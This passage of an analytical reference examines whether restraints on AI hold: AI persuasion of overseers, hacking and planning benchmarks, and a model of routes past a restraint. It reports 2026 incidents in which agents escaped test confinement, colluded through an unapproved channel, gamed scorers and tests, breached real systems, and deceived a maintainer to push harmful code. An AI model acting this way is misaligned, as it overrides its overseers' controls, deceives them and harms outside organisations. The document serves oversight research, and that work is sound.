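Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8, although the margins of error overlap. Grok 4 ranked low despite having scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, about double the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that gains in general capability are driving gains in persuasion. Their ranking supports this only weakly, and four models in each experiment are too few to test it.

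The advantage of the fact-heavy instruction did not replicate overall. The instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how much each conversation relied on sources and numbers, and found almost no link between this rating and opinion change. Urging the listener to take a concrete action had a much stronger link. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the number of claims drives persuasion, though rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims. Neither analysis assigned the number of claims at random, so the cause of AI's persuasiveness is less certain than the size of the effect.

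### Persuading an overseer

A trained overseer should be harder to persuade than these participants. The overseer knows that the other party is an AI and may expect it to press for approval. The overseer usually has rules about what to approve, may have to justify the decision to a manager, and can check a claim, ask a colleague or wait until the next day. The participants had none of these protections, and little or nothing depended on their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so even a large shift in opinion is weak evidence that someone would approve an action.

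Other differences make an overseer an easier target than the public. Few people will sit through the long conversation an influence campaign needs unless they are paid, but an overseer's job is to read what the AI writes. The effect also fades over months, which reduces the risk to elections but doesn't matter for an approval, because an approval takes effect at once.

How much a shift in opinion matters also depends on the overseer's initial confidence. Suppose an overseer approves a request only when at least 90% confident that it is safe, and an AI can add 14 points to that confidence. A request that the overseer thought 40% likely to be safe would reach 54% and still be rejected, while one that started at 80% would reach 94% and be approved. An AI with the persuasive power measured so far would be most dangerous in borderline cases, and a reviewer who handles hundreds of requests will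 see many of them.

Overseers can limit the AI's main advantage by capping the length and speed of its messages. In the experiments, these caps reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points but left the AI as persuasive as a coached championship debater. Checking all 37 claims in a typical uncapped conversation would take about three hours at five minutes each. Skipping the checks is risky because participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

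Nobody can yet quantify how these considerations balance. In an August 2026 test, an AI pressed a software maintainer, who reportedly refused, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often people refuse. Company thresholds for persuasion mostly concern influence on large numbers of people.

A suitable experiment would recruit people who already approve risky changes for a living and give them a realistic queue of requests over several weeks. Most requests would be sound, and a few would break rules the reviewers know. For each request, the researchers would randomly decide whether the reviewer saw only the written proposal or also talked to an advocate. The advocate could be an AI, a professional negotiator or a team of negotiators with prepared material. Reviewers would know that some advocates were AI systems arguing for bad requests. They would lose pay for each bad approval and have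 to defend their decisions to a superior.

The main outcome would be the share of bad requests that reviewers approve. The researchers would also have to count the good requests that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer could resist all persuasion by rejecting everything, which would be useless. To test which protections help, some reviewers could have a cap on message length or a colleague to consult.

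Such a study would need to be large because wrongful approvals should be rare. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes roughly 1,150 bad requests in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if a few reviewers make most of the mistakes. The study would also be a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, since reviewers who lose pay for bad approvals act against their own interest when they grant one. If the AI won clearly more bad approvals than the negotiating team, the forecast would be wrong in the setting where restraints depend on it. If the AI did no better than the team, its lead over debaters and canvassers would be weak evidence about human approval, although both the AI and the team might still win more bad approvals than a company could accept.

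## How AI hacking and long-term planning compare with skilled humans

To get past a restraint by technical means, an AI has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. If that takes many steps, it must also stick to its goal, notice when something goes wrong and change its approach. Models can now do many hacking tasks that used to need an expert, and some can finish an attack that would take a person about 20 hours, at least on an undefended network. Their planning is harder to measure, partly because the longest hacking tests also test planning.

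### A simulated company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking skill since 2023. In its shorter tests, a model has to find a weakness in a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

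Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

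AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation centred on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The improvement from 3 to 6 could therefore be luck, although the new success on Cooling Tower also suggests that the later version was better.

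The 20-hour estimate indicates how much work the simulated attack involves, but AISI gives no figure for how often human specialists would complete it. The results therefore don't show whether Mythos Preview is better than a specialist at this task. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones, because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's later finding that Astra had reached the Critical level did concern well-defended targets.

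### Hacking has risen faster than general ability

AISI also estimates a *time horizon* for hacking, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80%. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

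These estimates are near the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so nobody knows at what length it would start to fail. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task, compared with 100 million in the network simulations. Without the lower limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

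The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But the pre-Mythos trend does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also found a jump, using a different method. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

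General ability stayed closer to its trend. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. After a year, the faster rate puts models about two months ahead of the trend.

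General progress at Anthropic may explain part of Mythos Preview's lead in hacking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that progress on Anthropic's own index of many skills had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain was general. GPT-5.5, from another developer, was also ahead of the hacking trend, though by less. Hacking ability therefore seems to have risen faster than general ability, but how much faster is uncertain.

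AI abilities also vary within hacking. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large advance in building attacks that exploit software flaws, but not in finding the flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

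The organisations that used Mythos Preview to look for flaws also disagreed about how it compared with people and older tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Experts and AI tools had already searched heavily for flaws in curl, a data-transfer program, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools he had used before.

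### What a time horizon measures

METR publishes the best-known time horizons, which cover a wider range of work than AISI's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

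$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person a time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The steepness $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the ratio of the two horizons is 4 and $\beta$ is 1. The table compares the $\beta = 1$ curve with a steeper one that has the same 50% horizon.

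| Time a person needs | Chance of success, $\beta = 1$ | Chance of success, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | Over 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 98% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 25% | 4% |

With the steeper curve, the 80% horizon would be about 10 hours. Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because task length is a poor guide to whether the model can do a task. Task length was also a poor guide for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

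Models with the same 50% success rate can therefore gain different amounts from repeated tries. If a model has an independent 50% chance on each try at every task, three tries raise the share of tasks it completes to 87.5%. If it always succeeds at a third of the tasks, always fails at another third and has a 50% chance on each try at the rest, three tries raise that share only to 62.5%. An overseer who can't stop an AI from trying again should want to know which case is closer to the truth.

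An AI that gets only one attempt, or that a single failure would expose, needs a much higher success rate. On the curve with a $\beta$ of 1, the 99% horizon is 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. This extrapolates far beyond what METR reports. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

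Long horizons are also incomplete evidence of planning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, attributes most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Carrying out a long plan requires all of these. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks for success, so a model never has to decide what is worth doing. The tasks also don't include anyone trying to stop the model.

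METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software tasks with others, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons grew exponentially in the other domains too, but from different levels. A 16-hour horizon on software is therefore no reason to expect a 16-hour horizon on another kind of work, such as negotiation.

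### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The model cheated often, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested in its standard setup.

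| How METR counted the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model's limits. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its tasks. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating.

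Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest reading would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best models of its time at software and research.

Counting cheating as failure is right for estimating how much legitimate work a model can do. It is less suitable for judging whether a restraint would hold, since an AI trying to get past one has no reason to follow the rules. The cheating attempts that METR marked as failures are some evidence of skill at getting around limits, even though they don't raise the model's time horizon.

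### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the findings that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

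The same models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR had them design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an explanation from MIT Technology Review that training based on rewards for answers a computer can check is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

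Feedback on long-term plans is usually slow. A person who starts a business or a research programme may not learn for months whether the first decisions were good. A Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's offices as a small test of this kind. Its mistakes with prices and payments were failures of judgement that a long software task would not have revealed. It was a 2025 model, so its mistakes don't show how well current models would run a shop.

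### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (models that work through a task over many steps) complete its staff's research tasks without help. These estimates show how models do outside a benchmark. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from drawing METR's curve through those two estimates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

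| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

In seven months the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6 times, while the implied 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks but did not become reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the first two rows.

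Naam used more of OpenAI's data and also arrived at an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His comparable figure for Google was about nine minutes. He argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Extending METR's results to the latest models through the Epoch index gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI.

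Some of that difference comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times professionals who have never seen the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. So a four-hour task on METR's scale could take an OpenAI researcher 24 minutes. Even a tenfold correction leaves a roughly threefold gap, which the messiness of real work may explain.

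OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved, which may also have affected the trend. If staff now assign harder tasks, the models have improved more than the success rates indicate.

Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions. They succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs, 29% at building environments for training and testing models, and 25%, the lowest rate, at writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring a training run can take many hours without much planning, so a high success rate there is weak evidence of the ability to plan.

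OpenAI's researchers said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and were still better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. One of the researchers was not at all confident that this would last.

### Are hacking and planning separate skills?

AISI describes its network simulations as requiring "sustained planning and execution". A model can fail to finish The Last Ones because it can't exploit a particular weakness, or because it loses track of what it has learned. Some of METR's tasks are also cybersecurity tasks. Both measures have risen since 2024, and some of that agreement comes from the overlap in what they test.

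The models' results suggest that skill at single exercises is not enough to do well in a long simulation. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's exercises at one of the easier levels, about the same as other leading models. Its advantage was in the long simulation. It may have been better at keeping a long sequence of actions on course, or the exercises may have been too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI blames easy benchmarks for much of the early confusion about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

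A model could also do much better in the simulation by becoming slightly more reliable at each step, without planning any better. Suppose it has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and can't recover from a failure. It would need a 96.3% chance at each step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can try again, but they show why completing more attacks isn't clear evidence of better planning.

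Models also got further in the simulations when AISI allowed them more tokens, and were still improving at the maximum of 100 million. Some of what looks like planning may be the ability to keep trying for longer. This matters for restraining AI because an overseer can limit an AI's computing power without knowing how good its plans are.

The simulated networks test planning in a setting that stays the same while the model works, and where the model quickly finds out whether a step has succeeded. A plan to mislead an overseer over several months would depend on how people reacted, with little feedback until the end. Good results on The Last Ones are therefore better evidence that an AI can get through a neglected network than that it can deceive the people who run it. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, which would test whether a model can adapt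 to an opponent.

It would also help to separate the abilities that a single test combines. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the rubric method of Zhou and colleagues to 18 abilities used in many kinds of work, grouped into four families: memory, control of one's own thinking and actions, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills.

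Across the six AI systems profiled, performance varied more between abilities than between model families. If that also holds for hacking and planning, an overseer who switched to another developer's model would probably find much the same strengths and weaknesses. But the method relies on questions from existing benchmarks, so it can't measure a kind of planning that no benchmark includes.

A more direct test would give several dozen models three sets of tasks: single hacking exercises, long simulated attacks, and long projects that involve no hacking, such as running a simulated business for a year. Researchers would then check how well results on the exercises and projects together predict success in the attacks. If the exercises alone predicted it almost perfectly, long attacks would need little planning ability beyond what hacking skill already includes. If adding the project results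 made the predictions much better, planning would be a separate requirement, and a model that hacks very well but runs a business badly would be less likely to complete a long attack. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's suite every time, so the test would need exercises and attacks hard enough that the best models still fail many of them.

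## Does a restraint fail to one strong skill or only to several?

AI may go on being much better at hacking than at long-term planning. Its poor planning protects the overseers only if getting past a particular restraint takes planning as well as hacking. If the AI would need a plan that lasts for months, the restraint may hold until its planning catches up, however good its hacking becomes.

### Routes past a restraint

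A simple model, made up for this reference, covers both possibilities. A restraint has several routes past it. Each route requires certain skills at certain levels, and it opens on the date when the AI acquires the last of them. The restraint can fail from the date when the first route opens:

$$T = \min_{r}\;\max_{k \in r}\; t_k(\ell_{rk})$$

Here $\ell_{rk}$ is the level of skill $k$ that route $r$ requires, and $t_k(\ell_{rk})$ is the date when the AI reaches that level. The maximum is the date when the AI has reached every level a route requires, and the minimum is the earliest such date across routes.

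Suppose an AI reaches two levels of three skills on these invented dates.

| Skill | Moderate level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Persuasion | Year 2 | Year 6 |
| Planning | Year 5 | Year 9 |

Three routes lead past the restraint.

| Route | Skills required | Opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | High hacking and moderate planning | Year 5 |
| B | High persuasion | Year 6 |
| C | Moderate hacking, moderate persuasion and high planning | Year 9 |

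The restraint can fail from year 5. The AI becomes an outstanding hacker in year 3, but route A also requires planning, which the AI isn't good enough at until year 5. Someone who assumed the restraint would hold until the AI was strong at all three skills would expect it to last until year 9, four years too long.

Overseers can change when the restraint fails without changing the AI. Suppose they alter the restraint so that route A requires high planning, which delays that route from year 5 to year 9. The restraint lasts only one year longer, because route B still opens in year 6. Requiring moderate planning for route B as well would not delay it, because the AI reaches that level in year 5. If they require high planning for route B instead, all three routes open in year 9.

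Overseers can also easily strengthen the wrong part of a route. If they had left planning alone and made route A require even better hacking, which the AI reaches in year 4, the route would still open in year 5. The change might be worth making in case the AI's planning improves sooner than they expect.

Mistakes can make the restraint fail sooner. If an engineer leaves open a connection that should be closed, the AI gains a fourth route that might need only moderate hacking skill, and the restraint can fail from year 1.

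Overseers can calculate when a restraint could fail only from the routes around it that they have thought of. Overlooking a route can make the true date earlier than the calculated one but never later, which makes it a dangerous mistake. Overlooking a skill that a route requires is a cautious mistake, because that route will open no sooner than they calculated, and perhaps later.

Developers usually combine several restraints. If each would prevent the harm by itself, the AI has to get past all of them, so the combination lasts as long as the longest-lasting one. For example, if one restraint can fail from year 5 and another from year 8, together they last until year 8. This assumes that getting past one does not help the AI get past the other, which may be false if both run on the same computer system.

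### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows when AI will gain each skill, and on average this uncertainty makes a restraint fail earlier if there are several routes around it, and later if the only route needs several skills. Suppose two skills are each equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 9, independently of each other, so that each arrives in year 7 on average. If each skill opens its own route, the restraint fails in year 5 unless both skills are late, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is year 6. If the only route needs both skills, the restraint fails in year 9 unless both are early, so the average is year 8.

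| Restraint | Average date if the skills are independent | Average date if they arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| One route, one skill | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| One route, two skills | Year 8 | Year 7 |
| Two routes, one skill each | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| Four routes, one skill each | Year 5¼ | Year 7 |

The right-hand column shows the case where one skill arriving early means the others do too. When skills are this closely linked, it is less reassuring that defeating a restraint takes many skills, and less alarming that there are many ways to defeat it. AI benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two columns, at least for the skills that benchmarks cover.

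### Three ways for skills to combine

The skills an AI could use to defeat a restraint are *compensating* if strength in one makes up for weakness in another, *conjunctive* if the AI needs all of them, and *disjunctive* if any one is enough. The same AI can defeat a restraint under one of these rules and fail under another. In the table, the numbers in brackets are scores out of 100 for hacking, persuasion and planning.

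| AI | Compensating: average of at least 50 | Conjunctive: at least 50 in every skill | Disjunctive: at least 80 in any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (90, 30, 30) | Gets past | Fails | Gets past |
| All-rounder (50, 50, 50) | Gets past | Gets past | Fails |
| Strong at two (70, 70, 20) | Gets past | Fails | Fails |

A single overall score can predict when a restraint will fail only if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, or if the skills rise so closely together that it hardly matters how they combine. The view that the capability gap is one quantity depends on one of these conditions. Bostrom argues that an AI can use one great strength to acquire the others. This is a slow form of compensation, and it requires the AI to have enough time and resources to acquire them.

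The usual definition of superintelligence requires an AI to surpass humans at nearly every skill. The common reassurance that an AI can't be dangerous while it still makes silly mistakes similarly assumes that a dangerous AI must be good at nearly everything. By contrast, any one of Sotala's crucial capabilities would be enough to make an AI dangerous.

People can deny that intelligence has a single scale without choosing any of the three rules. They can still accept that skills have definite weights against a particular restraint, if a certain amount of extra persuasive skill reliably makes up for a certain lack of planning skill.

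The routes model can represent all three. Skills are conjunctive within a route, because the AI needs all of them, and disjunctive between routes that need one skill each, because any one of those skills is enough. Compensation, where strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, is represented by many routes, one for each sufficient mixture of skills. The model assumes that extra skill never makes an AI less likely to get past a restraint, which is doubtful.

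### The golem and the specialist

Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the jaggedness index, argue that unevenness may make an AI either more dangerous or safer. An AI with a superhuman skill may cause accidents because it lacks common sense, a risk they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend. But a specialist may be safer because it needs people to cover its weaknesses, and those people would probably watch it more closely. They think it arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a smooth AI, whose strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

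The claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. The specialist is safer if the harm requires a long, deliberate plan, since its weakest necessary skill limits it. The golem does damage that nobody planned, and an AI with more common sense might notice that an action was out of bounds and stop. The routes model leaves this out because it treats every skill as something that helps an AI get past a restraint.

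The reassuring claim also relies on people responding sensibly to an uneven AI. In the same paper, Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI's great strength in one area may overestimate its general competence and trust it too much. Overseers who made that mistake would supervise it less closely. The missing skills could also come from another AI instead of from people. The paper gives its authors' opinions, not company policy, but three sets of incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on both claims.

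### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of their hacking skill. They broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

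The agents were excellent hackers and found previously unknown flaws, but they badly misjudged what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating. OpenAI says that its scorer did not work as the agents supposed, so the extra effort did not improve their results.

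The agents also interfered with one another and trusted one another too easily. One agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. A few agents declined to take part.

About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. OpenAI thinks this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done alone. Suppose, for illustration, that getting past a restraint takes three discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making any given one. An agent working alone has a one in a billion chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 800,000. If they share what they find, the group has about a 70% chance of making any given discovery and a 34% chance of making all three.

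The attack therefore weakens the reassuring claim about specialists. An agent's gaps seem to protect the overseers less when many agents can pool their results. Keeping agents apart is itself a restraint, and it failed before the others did.

People also made the attack easier. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An internal team had noticed unapproved internet access in late May, but those leading the response to a security problem on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to act on several signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In later tests, running the model with the instructions and software of public ChatGPT cut its tendency to break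 into systems more than a hundredfold.

The choice of tasks probably mattered too. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. An AI that gives up on an impossible task has no reason to look for a way out, but these agents kept discussing the unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the attack.

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

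After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the connection open.

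The models used only basic techniques, so these breaches required much less skill than the attack on Hugging Face. They also understood their situation poorly. Claude Mythos 5 saw a 2026 date on the systems it reached and took it as proof that they were staged. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

In July this looked like a clear case of the golem. Anthropic thought that the models had mostly acted on a false belief, and that the failure had more to do with how the tests were run than with the models. In September, Anthropic revised that judgement and added a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It now attributes the breaches to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its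 task.

The revision is based partly on experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. They also restarted the original run with clearer signs that it was not a simulation. Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

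The model therefore seems to have been able to recognise its situation but not to have done so. This complicates the golem claim, because greater intelligence might not remove such a weakness. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

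A mistaken belief can also help an AI get past a restraint. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's account of its situation convinced the monitor as well.

These cases are weak evidence about confinement because the confinement was missing, so the models did not have to defeat it. Anthropic believes that none of the cases would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In terms of the routes model, somebody had added an easy route by mistake.

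### The maintainer who refused

The third set of events took place at the AI Security Institute between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not call for against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

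In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. AISI found no sign that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

Technical skill wasn't enough here, because the agent also had to persuade the maintainer. AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments, but the maintainer was in a stronger position than the participants in those experiments, because they could inspect the code and had a reason to care whether it was safe. The refusal is some evidence that requiring human approval can restrain an AI that is a strong hacker and, in other settings, a strong persuader.

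This is only one refusal, however, and an AI that succeeded with 95% of maintainers would still be refused on its first attempt one time in twenty. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The Institute had made the agents' actions easier by giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse, so that it could measure everything the models were able to do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated environment that separated them from the Institute's other systems.

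### What the cases leave open

The table sets the three groups of incidents side by side.

| Incidents | Where the agents were strong | Where they were weak | What people had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Finding unknown flaws, sharing results | Judging what the task required, questioning one another's instructions | Reduced the safeguards, missed early signs |
| Anthropic's tests | Persistence, basic hacking | Reasoning honestly about whether the systems were real | Left a connection open by mistake |
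| AISI's test | Persistence, hacking | Winning over the maintainer | Allowed internet access, switched off filters |

None of these agents was better than its overseers at everything, so the incidents count against the idea that restraints are safe until an AI is much smarter than people overall. They count less against the more careful claim that well-run restraints are safe until then, because only the OpenAI agents overcame a barrier that was in place, and much of the usual monitoring was off at the time.

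The incidents can't show which skills were necessary, because all the agents were both good at hacking and able to work for a long time without help. Anthropic's runs, for example, lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Nobody has repeated the events with an agent that hacks equally well but loses track after an hour, so it is unclear whether hacking was enough or whether some planning was also required. Morris and colleagues think that an AI probably needs at least some memory or planning skill to have a large effect, even if it is outstanding at something else.

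Published incidents also don't show how often restraints hold, because companies publish them when something goes wrong, and a restraint that holds leaves nothing to investigate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is not the rate at which restraints fail, because in most of those runs the model may never have had a reason to leave the exercise.

Whether a restraint fails depends on how often an AI tries to get past it as well as on its ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses six pathways to harm separately and treats each as requiring both an attempt and a success. The routes model gives only the date from which an attempt could succeed. An AI that tries in 1 of every 10,000 runs and succeeds in half of its attempts would get past the restraint about 50 times in a million runs. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test, 9 runs in 43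 against 1 in 35, could reflect a difference in how readily they try as much as a difference in skill.

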